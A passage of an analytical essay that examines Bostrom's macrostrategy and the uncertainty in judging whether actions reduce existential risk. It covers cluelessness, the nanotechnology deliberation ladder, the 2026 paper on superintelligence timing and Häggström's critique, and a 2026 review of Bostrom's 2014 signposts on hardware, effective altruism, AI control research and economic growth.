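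None of this requires a date for the arrival of AI, so signs don't depend on point predictions, though they do depend on predictions about behaviour. The teams in the model can't negotiate, all feel the same enmity, and lose one unit of speed for each unit of safety they gain. Armstrong and colleagues mention that secrecy can hinder the trust rivals may need to agree to be more careful. A safety channel between the United States and China could therefore reduce the danger, even though the model's results are mostly a reason against sharing information.

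The finding about ignorance is also less useful now. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own ability to build powerful AI, because nobody knew how hard it would be. In 2026, Bostrom wrote that it was unclear who was ahead, but that any lead was only a few months. Companies that can estimate this much are no longer like the ignorant teams, so the relevant comparison for them is between the last two columns of the table, where the sign depends on enmity and skill.

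### Ethics and policy in the dark

Bostrom had earlier raised a more general doubt about judging new technologies. It appears in two versions of a 2007 essay, *Technological revolutions: Ethics and policy in the dark* and *Technological revolutions and the problem of prediction*. In the abstract, he lists three difficulties in assessing a technological revolution early. Its long-term effects are unpredictable, the role of human agency in bringing it about is problematic, and it may change culture and perhaps human nature as well as material conditions.

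Bostrom's précis *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006) gives historical examples of technology's long-term consequences. Farming made people's diets worse, at least at first, but the denser populations it supported eventually led to much faster cultural and technological development. Gutenberg used his printing press to print Bibles, and it helped bring about the Reformation and the scientific revolution. A few centuries later, printers used an improved version to mass-produce *Mein Kampf*. Bostrom suggested imagining how well an ethical assessment would have worked at the time. He thought this might make people more modest about predicting long-term consequences and more attentive to the further technologies that a new one makes possible.

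An adviser in 1448 could have estimated how much printing would lower the price of a Bible, but would have lacked nearly all the important terms in the expected-value formula. If the missing terms could be large and either positive or negative, the price estimate would barely help the adviser judge the sign of printing's expected value. Philosophers call this cluelessness.

Changes in human nature also affect the values in the formula. *Technological revolution*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry, explains that earlier revolutions changed people's relationship with the natural world, while future ones might directly change their memory, mood or lifespan. People might then want different things. The adviser of 1448 might have counted the Reformation as a disaster, although many of his descendants would have been grateful for it. A fixed standard such as total welfare avoids this difficulty, but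 only for people who accept it.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom replied to the extreme doubt that we can predict anything about the future. He wrote that there is "a vast gulf" between knowing exactly what will happen and having no clue, and that humanity is at "some offshore place in that gulf". The future is predictable to some degree if we can rule out even one scenario, or if we have grounds to call one set of probabilities less reasonable than another. He also thought it might be easier to foresee which important capabilities people will eventually acquire than how they will use them.

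This reply shows that some signs may be knowable, but not which ones. Existential risk is an easier case than printing in one respect, because extinction would settle humanity's future, whereas the effects of cheap books kept branching. But we would still need to know whether an action makes extinction more or less likely, and its intermediate effects can branch just as much. For example, a grant for research on controlling AI might also help a reckless company build it sooner.

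Binder describes one way this could happen. A government that fears nuclear war may accept more risk from AI than is best for humanity. Suppose its AI currently carries a 12% risk, which it considers too high, but it would launch at 9%. A more careful company plans to wait until the risk from its own AI falls to 1%. If the company publishes a technique that cuts the government's risk to 8%, the government launches immediately, and humanity faces an 8% risk instead of the 1% it might have faced. The figures are invented, but in some circumstances even "solutions to the control problem", among the safest entries on Bostrom's list of signposts, can have an unfavourable sign.

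### Why a ranking needs more

Bostrom said in his 2014 talk, "It's not enough that something you could do would do good." Suppose a donor can afford to fund only one of two projects, both of which would certainly reduce existential risk. The first would reduce it by between 0.01 and 0.5 percentage points, and the second by between 0.05 and 0.1. The donor knows the sign of each effect, but can't tell which project to fund without a better estimate of the first.

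Some projects can be ranked without exact figures. If one AI safety project would remove a fifth of the risk from AI and another a tenth, the first is better whether that risk is 2% or 50%. The size of the risk matters when the alternative is in another field. Suppose a pandemic project would halve a 3% risk, reducing it by 1.5 percentage points. The better AI project would reduce risk by more only if the risk from AI is above 7.5%. A donor choosing between the two must know whether it is above that level, but doesn't need an exact figure.

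Dates also matter more for rankings than for signs. A ten-year training programme for safety researchers might be worth 10 if powerful AI arrives after it ends and nothing otherwise, while a two-year engineering project might be worth 4 on the same terms. Neither can do harm, so their signs don't depend on the date. If there is a 95% chance that AI is more than two years away, the engineering project has an expected value of 3.8. The training programme ranks higher if the chance that AI is more than ten years away is above 38%.

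Even here, the donor needs probabilities for a range of dates rather than a single predicted date. They would value the training programme at 0 if they planned for AI in exactly nine years, and at the full 10 if they planned for exactly eleven. With a 40% chance that AI takes more than ten years, the programme is worth 4, barely more than the engineering project.

So the claim about signs holds up better than the claim about priorities. Macrostrategists can sometimes use rough conditional probabilities to judge whether more of something would be good, without a date or an exact measure of the benefit. It therefore makes sense to look for signs first, as Bostrom proposed, when little else is known. The claim about priorities is true only in the narrow sense that a ranking doesn't require a point prediction either. A ranking usually does require estimates of size, cost and timing, and macrostrategists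 who want to advise a donor have to get these from forecasters and policy analysts or do the same kind of work themselves.

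## What to do when the sign keeps changing

A donor may find that her answer reverses each time she thinks harder about a project. She may be on what Bostrom calls a deliberation ladder, a series of crucial considerations that all concern the same goal but point in alternating directions. His main example in the 2014 talk was whether to fund nanotechnology. Several of the considerations in it come from *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book by the engineer Eric Drexler.

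| New consideration | Fund nanotechnology? |
|---|---|
| It could greatly improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. | Yes |
| Armies or terrorists could use it to make weapons that threaten humanity's existence. | No |
| Somebody will develop it sooner or later, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will get there first. | Yes |
| The responsible people are already ahead, so more money would only bring it sooner and leave less time to prepare. | No |
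| Nobody will prepare seriously until a huge project is under way, and a project that starts earlier takes longer. | Yes, immediately |
| Superintelligence or surveillance everywhere might arrive first and remove much of the danger. | No, oppose funding |
| Opposition would anger scientists whose cooperation could achieve more. | Don't oppose it, and work with the researchers on safeguards |

The least obvious argument is that starting sooner can give people more time to prepare. Suppose a nanotechnology project would take twenty years if it started today, but only twelve if it started in ten years, because other sciences would have advanced in the meantime. Starting today would bring nanotechnology two years sooner, but it would give people twenty years to prepare instead of twelve.

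The last reversal is less troubling than the others because it concerns only whether to campaign for slower progress. A small group can believe that slower progress would be better and also that campaigning for it would lose too much goodwill to be worthwhile. Bostrom still put "No" beside nanotechnology on his list of signposts. The earlier reversals all concern whether faster progress is good, and Bostrom saw no reason to think he had found the last of them. He said a similar series of reversals about voting ended only because "we ran out of steam".

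### Why ordinary life has fewer ladders

Someone who wants a healthy family, a successful career and some relaxation rarely has this problem. Billions of people have pursued those aims and seen what happened, so the basics, such as the need to eat, are already known. Evolution may also have given people preferences that they can satisfy in familiar surroundings. A utilitarian, however, cares about what advanced civilisations will do billions of years from now, which nobody has any experience of.

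The utilitarian's goal of increasing total happiness is also harder to understand. If the universe is infinite and contains infinite happiness, adding one more happy life doesn't make the total any larger.

Bostrom also suggested that humanity may be close to a turning point, such as the arrival of superintelligence. People can see some of what will shape the future, but don't yet know what to do about it. This matters far more to a utilitarian than to most people, who don't value raising a thousand children a thousand times as much as raising one. Finally, he suggested that thinkers have only recently found the right tools for exploring these questions and are still making basic discoveries with them.

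The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If the tools are new, the discoveries should eventually slow down, and it makes sense to wait and think. If the problem is a lack of experience, more thinking may only turn up more considerations that change the sign, because nobody will learn how the far future turned out in time to use that knowledge.

### Cluelessness

Philosophers had already raised a more general doubt. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) summarises James Lenman's objection that we are almost entirely clueless about the actual consequences of what we do. His target was consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong. Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. Sparing her seems obviously kind, but she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

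The philosopher Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that many such cases are harmless. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might leaving her on the pavement, and neither story is more plausible. The two possibilities cancel out, leaving only the foreseeable benefit. Greaves called this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, there are real reasons to expect large unforeseen effects in each direction, and no clear way to weigh them.

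The nanotechnology ladder is a complex case. The fear that irresponsible people will develop nanotechnology first does not mirror the worry about preparation time, so we have no reason to expect the two to cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails. If it does, even helping the old lady is harder to justify than Greaves thought.

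Andreas Mogensen reached a stronger conclusion, that no compelling decision theory takes both the long term and our uncertainty seriously while still supporting the usual priorities of effective altruists. His argument combines deep uncertainty with a permissive decision rule called maximality. Suppose a donor can't settle on one probability for each outcome and accepts a range of reasonable ones. A grant might have an expected value of +3 on some of these probabilities and −2 on others. Under maximality, she may choose any option unless another is better on every reasonable set of probabilities, so she may make the grant or refuse it.

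A participant in the EA Forum discussion *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* objected that similar arguments apply to self-interest, yet nobody takes them as a reason to walk into the road without looking. Bostrom's point about experience is a good answer. People know what tends to happen to pedestrians who don't look, but they have no such record for civilisations.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

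DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, starts from a deeper problem than uncertainty, which is that people haven't thought of many of the futures that matter and can picture others only in outline. "Humans settle space", for example, covers both wonderful futures and terrible ones. Someone who had never heard of the problem of controlling AI might want to speed up the development of superintelligence to prevent other disasters. People today may be missing something equally important.

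Suppose the known effects of a grant add up to +10, while the unknown effects might reasonably add anything from −100 to +100. DiGiovanni argues against counting the unknown effects as zero just because we can't tell whether they are good or bad overall, since being unable to weigh the reasons on each side is different from knowing that they balance. The total could therefore be anything from −90 to +110. If the grant were a little better, with known effects of +15, the range would be −85 to +115, and we still couldn't tell whether the grant is good.

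He applies this even to preventing AI from taking control from people. Research meant to help might speed up AI or make companies complacent. Comparing a future run by people with one run by AI also requires knowing what each would do with its power. He concludes that impartial altruism, the wish to do the most good for everyone counted impartially, gives nobody a reason to prefer one strategy to another. *Cluelessness*, a later summary of the argument, adds that this doesn't mean nothing matters, because people may still have other reasons to act, such as obligations to their families.

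*The Train to Arbitraryland*, a reply on the EA Forum, asks where the line falls between understanding a decision well enough to trust a best guess and understanding it too poorly. DiGiovanni accepts that the line is hard to draw, but thinks we understand too little to trust our best guesses about how to promote the impartial good. The reply is right that the line is vague, but there can still be clear cases on each side, and a guess about the next billion years looks much more like a case for suspending judgment than a guess about a headache pill does.

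### Are forecasts any safer?

Unawareness usually does more damage to a judgment of sign than to a forecast. A forecaster who has to say whether AI will pass a certain test by 2030 can count every surprise as a "yes" or a "no", and the probability can be off by at most 100 percentage points. Someone deciding whether to speed AI up must also judge how good or bad those surprises would be. One she has never imagined could matter more than all the others together, and there is no limit on how far off her estimate of value can be.

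The sign of an action's effect often depends on a very small difference. A forecast of 10% is useful even if the right figure is 12%. But if a grant appears to reduce the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.99%, an overlooked effect of 0.02 percentage points in the other direction would mean that the grant increases the risk overall. An error that scales both figures equally would not change the sign.

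The contrast between forecasting and macrostrategy nearly disappears under maxipok, where judging whether an action helps or harms means making a conditional forecast about an event centuries away. Forecasters have no better record on such questions than macrostrategists do.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney addressed a related worry, that the effects of present actions will fade away. In a simplified version of his model, an action raises the probability that civilisation survives by p, and survival is worth v per year. Each year there is a chance r that some later event cancels the difference, perhaps because civilisation dies out anyway. Then:

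expected value = p × v / r

The difference lasts 100 years on average if r is 1%, and 10,000 years if r is 0.01%. Tarsney also considered a civilisation that spreads through space at a steady speed. The number of stars it reaches grows with the cube of time, so the expected value of settling them is proportional to 1/r⁴. Halving r therefore makes that value sixteen times as large. He concluded that trying to improve the far future can be worth more than helping people now, although the result may depend on tiny chances of enormous civilisations.

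This is a good reply to someone who thinks an action's effects eventually fade away, but not to DiGiovanni, because the model assumes that the action makes survival more likely and that survival is good. If p were actually negative, a low r would make the action's harm last longer.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

On the nanotechnology ladder, each new argument replaces the previous answer completely. Holden Karnofsky described this danger more generally in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), an essay for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. A sequence thinker breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. If a conclusion depends on five independent guesses, each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only 33%.

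A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives and weighs their conclusions by how much she trusts each. One perspective might be a detailed model, and another the crude observation that similar plans have gone badly. An uncertain argument can't dominate the decision just because its conclusion is extreme. If it implies that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another, she gives it no more weight than if the figure were ten.

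Cluster thinking about nanotechnology might lead to modest support for safeguards and little enthusiasm for a huge project, and one more clever argument would be unlikely to change that. But it could also lead people to underreact to a real crucial consideration. The walker who finds that her compass is broken, for example, should ignore it completely rather than average its reading with her other evidence.

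Karnofsky also noticed that people who rely on cluster thinking often have sensible views on subjects they know little about, but improve less with study. Sequence thinkers ask naive questions at first but eventually understand the subject more deeply. This is a reason for donors to use cluster thinking when they must decide this month, and for researchers looking for crucial considerations to follow single arguments as far as they go.

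### A different standard and a different sign

People can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about its sign. In 2014 Bostrom mostly assumed utilitarianism and wanted AI to arrive a little more slowly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he instead counts only people who are already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and on many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

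His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The 40 years he assumes people have left without it are roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. The 1,400 years with it are about 1 / 0.0007, because he assumes medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

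(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The limit falls to 33% if superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, or to 67% if it would also make life twice as good.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research makes AI less dangerous. The table shows the best delay if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| How people value future years | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
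|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years are discounted at 3% | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Same discount, and life with AI is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| As above, and extra years matter less the longer one lives | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

In the first row, the best time to launch an AI that starts above about 19% risk is when its risk falls to that level. Waiting another year would then raise the chance of a safe launch by about 2.3% of its current value, but about 2.5% of people would die during the year. Binder's rule, which also counts future generations, gave a level of about 1% for the same rate of progress, with other existential risks at 0.1% a year. The risk would take about 28 years to fall from 19% to 1%, and throughout that time further delay would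 be bad by Bostrom's 2026 standard but good by Binder's.

Bostrom's later models allow the speed of safety research to vary. He expects it to be fastest just after developers have built a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their work. Waiting earlier achieves less, so he sometimes finds it best to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

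The paper leaves out what Bostrom calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He notes that nobody can simply choose when superintelligence arrives, and he denies that the analysis supports any particular policy by itself. In replies to readers, he said he had picked the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable". He also thought that if people could become safe from disease and disaster in other ways, the same standard would favour much slower AI development.

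The paper is less of a reversal than it may appear, because *Superintelligence* had already concluded that faster hardware looks good on the person-affecting standard and bad on the impersonal one. Bostrom changed which standard he analysed at length.

### Häggström's objection

That choice upset the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had long admired Bostrom's work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom can deny recommending haste by saying he was only exploring one standard. Häggström wants him to take responsibility for publishing this analysis now and leaving the impersonal one for a future that may never come.

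Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what living people want. Many of them care about future generations, and most would be appalled to hear that a long life could justify a large risk of killing everyone. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives, but thinks it may roughly cancel out, since the young care about the old and the old about the young. That leaves out concern for people not yet born. Finally, Häggström objects that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees.

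Bostrom told other critics that he would neither argue that the person-affecting standard is correct nor endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that it is useful to study the parts separately. He replied to the point about consent that one can work out how a choice would affect people without first deciding who should make it.

This is a reasonable defence of the method. Bostrom's earlier papers explored the impersonal standard in much the same way, and the title of this one refers to "existing people". His presentation is harder to defend, because in the conclusion he calls surgery the appropriate comparison without repeating that this depends on whom one counts. Readers can easily take the conclusion as general advice. Clark (2026) introduced the paper in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter about AI research, under a heading that ended "so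 we should go for it".

In the discussion of the paper, a reader calculated how much the omission matters. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, people maximise their life expectancy, at about 1,120 years, by waiting eight months to launch. If they would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of future generations, they could wait about 11 years. By Bostrom's formula, the risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%. People who care even moderately about future generations should therefore want a much longer delay than the paper's main figures suggest.

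### What Bostrom suggests doing

Bostrom ended his 2014 talk with suggestions for people who suspect they are missing crucial considerations. One was to avoid acting hastily, particularly in ways that can't be reversed. A donor who keeps her money can still spend it next year, but a scientist can't unpublish the recipe for a dangerous virus. But waiting can also have irreversible effects. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom warned in a 2026 paper that a short pause in AI development might become a permanent ban.

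He also recommended more analysis, and gave this as the reason for his own choice of work. Suppose a grant is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of harm, so its expected value is zero. A study that identifies the right sign 60% of the time will favour the grant half the time, and the grant's expected value will then be (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2. If the donor makes the grant only in those cases, the study is worth 1 unit on average, and she shouldn't fund it if the money could do more good than that elsewhere. If DiGiovanni is right that people can't tell whether their judgments of the far future are better than chance, the donor can't tell whether the study is worth anything.

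Another suggestion was to change one's estimates less than a new argument seems to require. Suppose a plan looked worth +10 until a new argument made it look worth −10, and experience suggests a 40% chance that a later argument will restore the original value. The plan's expected value is then (0.6 × −10) + (0.4 × 10) = −2. This is still negative, but stopping the plan is a much lower priority than it would be at −10. The expected value becomes positive only if the chance of another reversal is above 50%. But people who follow this advice will respond too weakly whenever the new argument is correct, as Bostrom's own argument about the importance of existential risk may be.

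Bostrom proposed an imaginary parliament as a metaphor for handling uncertainty about ethics. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the probability that it is true, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Those who care only about existing people might accept a longer delay to AI in return for much more research on ageing, which would reduce what those people lose by waiting. The reader's calculation suggests that such a bargain could greatly reduce the risk while lowering life expectancy only modestly. But nobody knows how to assign probabilities to moral theories, and the result may depend on the rules of bargaining.

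He also suggested giving more weight to nearer and more convenient goals. Someone who is partly selfish and partly altruistic might follow her selfish side until her altruistic reasoning settles down. A government could concentrate on saving its present citizens. Shulman and Thornley think that goal alone would justify a great deal of work against catastrophes. This approach makes decisions easier, but those decisions still affect the far future. If the utilitarian view is right, people who take this advice may neglect nearly everything that matters.

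Bostrom's final suggestion was to build civilisation's capacity to think wisely about these questions, by which he meant the inclination to use power well more than power itself. Wiser successors could correct our mistakes, so this seems useful whichever way the present arguments turn out. But it is slow and hard to measure, and efforts to promote wisdom may promote cleverness instead, which could speed up dangerous technology. He admitted that a further crucial consideration might show even this suggestion to be wrong, but he thought it a reasonable guess.

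### Separating the method from the values

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp think values enter the analysis long before anyone compares moral theories. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that much of the study of existential risk fuses its methods with a set of values that few people hold in full: utilitarianism, longtermism and the hope of transforming humanity through technology.

The definition of existential risk, for example, includes permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Suppose everyone agrees to live peacefully on Earth for as long as it remains habitable and never settle space. A utilitarian who hopes for trillions of future lives might call this an existential catastrophe, while someone else might call it a success. An analyst who reports that a policy "raises existential risk" may therefore be making a moral judgment that looks like a factual one. Cremer and Kemp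 want researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the ethics of extinction and the question of which futures are worth having.

The charge is fair as far as the definition goes. An analyst could respond by reporting the probabilities of extinction, lasting tyranny and a peaceful life on Earth separately, and letting readers value each one. But she can't call anything positive or negative without a standard of value, so macrostrategy can't become as neutral as forecasting. The best she can do is state her standard and show the result under others, as Bostrom did for hardware in 2014.

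Even then, somebody has to choose which standards to examine. Cremer and Kemp worry that a small, unrepresentative group makes such choices for everyone, and they want more democratic ways of judging risks. Macrostrategists choose their own objectives, whereas officials who follow the Green Book take theirs from ministers, whom voters can remove.

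## How the sign judgments of 2014 look in 2026

A macrostrategist's mistakes are harder to catch than those of a minister, whom voters can remove if policies turn out badly, because it is often unclear what would count as a mistake in macrostrategy. Bostrom presented his list of signposts in July 2014, and we can now check it against more than twelve years of events. For each entry, we can ask whether the world moved the way he wanted, whether his reasons have held up, and whether the sign was correct.

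We can observe the answers to the first two questions, at least in part. To observe the answer to the third, we would have to compare our history with one in which, say, computers improved more slowly, and follow both to the end. We would learn little even from surviving the arrival of superintelligence. Suppose fast hardware progress is equally likely to have raised the risk of extinction from 10% to 12% or lowered it to 8%. Extinction would raise the probability that fast progress was harmful from 50% to 60%, but nobody would be left to observe it. Survival would lower that probability only to 49%.

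People in the neighbouring fields have narrower checks, which also leave something out.

| What people check | How they check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Score the probability against what happened | Whether acting on the forecast did any good |
| Foresight exercise | Ask experts years later which of the listed technologies exist | Whether the country should have wanted them |
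| Grand strategy | Compare the state's ends with how events turned out | What would have happened without the strategy |
| Policy appraisal | Compare predicted costs and benefits with measured ones, ideally using similar places without the policy | Effects that come too late or spread too widely to measure |

### Computer hardware

Bostrom wanted slower progress in computer hardware, but according to Gan, the computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, it would have grown about 17 million-fold in the twelve years after the talk.

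Better chips explain only part of this growth. If a dollar bought roughly twice as much computing every two years, that would account for a 64-fold increase. Companies would have achieved the remaining factor of 260,000 by buying more chips and running them for longer. Bostrom's question was about hardware, so the total overstates how far events went against his wishes.

His first reason, that faster computers would bring AI sooner, has held up well. AI companies have made much of their progress by training larger models on more data. On the same assumption about prices, a training run that costs $100 million today would have cost $6.4 billion in 2014, and few companies would have paid for it.

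His second reason was that people with enormous computing power might build AI without really understanding what they were doing. This was largely right. Developers design a neural network and a training process, but nobody writes the finished program line by line. Finding out what happens inside a model is now a branch of safety research, and Gan points out that safety research competes for chips with efforts to build stronger models.

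According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom also expected more hardware to give small projects a better chance, and thought these projects were less likely to care about safety. The opposite happened among the most advanced systems, because each generation needed so much more computing than the last that only a few large companies could afford to compete. Cheaper computing did help many smaller groups run and adapt models that others had trained, so Bostrom was more accurate about who would use powerful AI than about who would build it first.

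None of this settles the sign. Bostrom also didn't mention in the talk that capable AI models help with safety research. Gan cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that today's models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Amodei's company sells such models, so he has a financial interest in the claim, but Bostrom argued much the same in his 2026 paper on timing. If they are right, slower hardware might still be better overall, but a year's delay in 2015 would have been much less useful than a year's delay now.

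### The effective altruism movement

In the talk, Bostrom called the growth of effective altruism "robustly good" and gave almost no reasons. In *Superintelligence*, he wanted a larger group of capable people and donors who take the future seriously. That group grew for several years, and FHI's finances give some idea of how much. Sandberg reports that a few private donors had given a total of £760,000 before 2016. Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest funder, then granted the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI grew from three salaried researchers besides Bostrom to about 40 staff.

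By 2022 the movement had another very rich donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He had set out to earn money to give away, with encouragement from Will MacAskill. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, describes a summer when half the people in FHI's building seemed to be travelling to and from the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning his philanthropy. FTX collapsed that November. Bankman-Fried had secretly used customers' money, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

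Bostrom counts something as robustly positive if it helps across a wide range of scenarios. In the scenario that occurred, the movement inspired a man who defrauded a very large number of people, and it lent him respectability. The movement may still have done more good than harm on average. But its supporters should have worried about whether it was robustly positive, because they had few ways of noticing if a major donor was dishonest.

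The movement's ties to AI companies raise a harder question about the sign. Ough recalls that Elon Musk and Sam Altman praised *Superintelligence*, and that Musk made the first major donation to AI safety work. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in December 2015, and Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million in 2017. Former OpenAI staff, some with ties to effective altruism, founded Anthropic in 2021. Its early investors included Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to work on existential risk who occasionally visited FHI. FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022.

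People and money from the movement helped to build companies that have advanced AI, although Bostrom wanted AI to arrive a little more slowly. A strong new competitor also shortens the lead that he wanted the front-runner to have, so two entries marked "yes" on his list, the movement and the front-runner's lead, turned out to conflict.

The usual defence, which may be true, is that somebody would have built advanced AI anyway, and that it is better for careful people to be among the leaders. Anthropic may have made the world safer if it drew researchers and customers away from less careful companies, or more dangerous if it mainly made those companies hurry. Nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

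### Work on controlling AI

Bostrom wanted faster progress on the control problem, and research on it has grown a great deal. Sandberg recalls that FHI hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and that its staff later had to persuade AI practitioners that the subject had any real science in it. The leading AI companies now have safety teams.

But Bostrom asked for solutions, and the number of researchers is a poor measure of those. According to Gan, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. In his scenario, research has to halve the danger from the most powerful model almost six times to bring it within a limit of about 1% a month. If a company devotes all its computing to safety, this takes about 17 months at the productivity he assumes, and almost three years at half that productivity. Without knowing which figure is closer to the truth, we can't say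 how much of the problem the field has solved. So even the first of the three questions has only a partial answer for this entry.

Some safety research has also made AI more capable. Ough mentions that Jan Leike, after a period at FHI, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies now use in every major language model. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. This lets people teach a model what they want without having to solve the old control problem difficulty of writing it down as a formula.

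This safety research also made language models much more useful, as faster hardware can. In 2022 OpenAI researchers, including Leike, reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times as large. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used the method and drew a great deal of money into AI.

We can compare the two effects with a rough calculation. Suppose each year of preparation reduces the risk from AI by 1 percentage point, and the method brought powerful AI forward by six months. Losing that time would add half a point of risk, so the method would have been worth developing if it directly reduced the risk by more than half a point. Both effects are smaller if other people would soon have had the same idea, and companies had an obvious commercial reason to look for such a method. This follows from Bostrom's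 principle that the value of a discovery is only the value of having it sooner, which applies to the harm as well as the benefit.

It would be reasonable to keep the "yes" beside this entry without assuming that everything called safety research belongs under it, an assumption Bostrom never made.

### Economic growth

Bostrom put a question mark beside economic growth, so there is no sign judgment to check. Leopold Aschenbrenner, while an intern at FHI, began trying to determine the sign with the economist Philip Trammell. In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises existential risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

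Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) had explained much of the reasoning in a version from the previous December. They begin with state risk, the danger that comes from living with existing technology. Each level of technology has a hazard rate, the yearly chance that people cause an existential catastrophe. The chance of surviving is:

survival = e^(−total hazard)

Total hazard is the sum of the hazard rates over all future years. Faster growth means spending fewer years at each stage. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, getting through the dangerous stages in fifty years instead of a hundred raises the chance of survival from 90.5% to 95.1%.

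Stopping is the worst choice in this model. If technology stays at a level with a hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of survival is 37% after 1,000 years and almost zero after 10,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

The argument requires the hazard to fall towards zero eventually. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason for optimism is that richer people are willing to give up more for safety. They write the hazard rate as:

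hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep rather than give up for safety. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. They assume that β is greater than both α and 1. While a society is poor, the best policy is to consume everything, so the hazard rises with technology. Once it is rich enough, people give up more and more consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

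Long-term survival then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Doubling people's consumption has to cut the value of an extra dollar by more than half. If the value falls by exactly half, the hazard falls too slowly and catastrophe is still certain. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, doubling consumption cuts the value to about 35% of what it was. In that example, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance to about 65.7%.

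That is a small gain, and it depends on several conditions, including that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology grows as (1 + t)^k, while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule and divide the hazard by (1 + t)². If k is 0.5, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%, but if k is 1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Faster computer chips probably speed up AI more than diplomacy or disease control, so the model gives little reason to reverse Bostrom's judgment about hardware.

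The model is also less useful when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than living with it, which Bostrom thought was true of AI. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes the December 2025 version on this point. If growth only brings risky experiments forward, the total risk from them stays the same. If running many experiments at once is disproportionately dangerous, faster growth raises the total risk from them. Even then, the safest growth rate is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

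An invented example shows why. Let g be the yearly growth rate in per cent, and suppose state risk adds 8/g percentage points to the total risk and the risk of new experiments adds 2 × g. The total is 10 points at 1% growth, 8 points at 2%, and 10 points again at 4%. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to 2%, but beyond that they have to choose between more wealth and less risk.

The last condition is that governments respond sensibly as their countries get richer. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of the first version, objected that states may fund dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they are. The competition over AI chips makes this objection more serious than it may have seemed in 2019. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their result.

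Other critics have questioned the source of the risk. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the 2020 version tied existential risk to consumption, when technology is the more plausible source, according to *Summary*, an EA Forum post on his paper. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since made technology the source, which they believe answers his objection. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that the 2020 formula was meant for an economy that people still control. An AI in charge of the economy might underestimate the danger of growth if its values had become fixed before anyone recognised that danger.

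The model therefore replaces Bostrom's question mark with a conditional answer. Broad growth probably reduces existential risk if governments spend enough of the proceeds on safety, but growth that comes mainly from a race to build superintelligence could easily increase it.

### Influence as a measure of success

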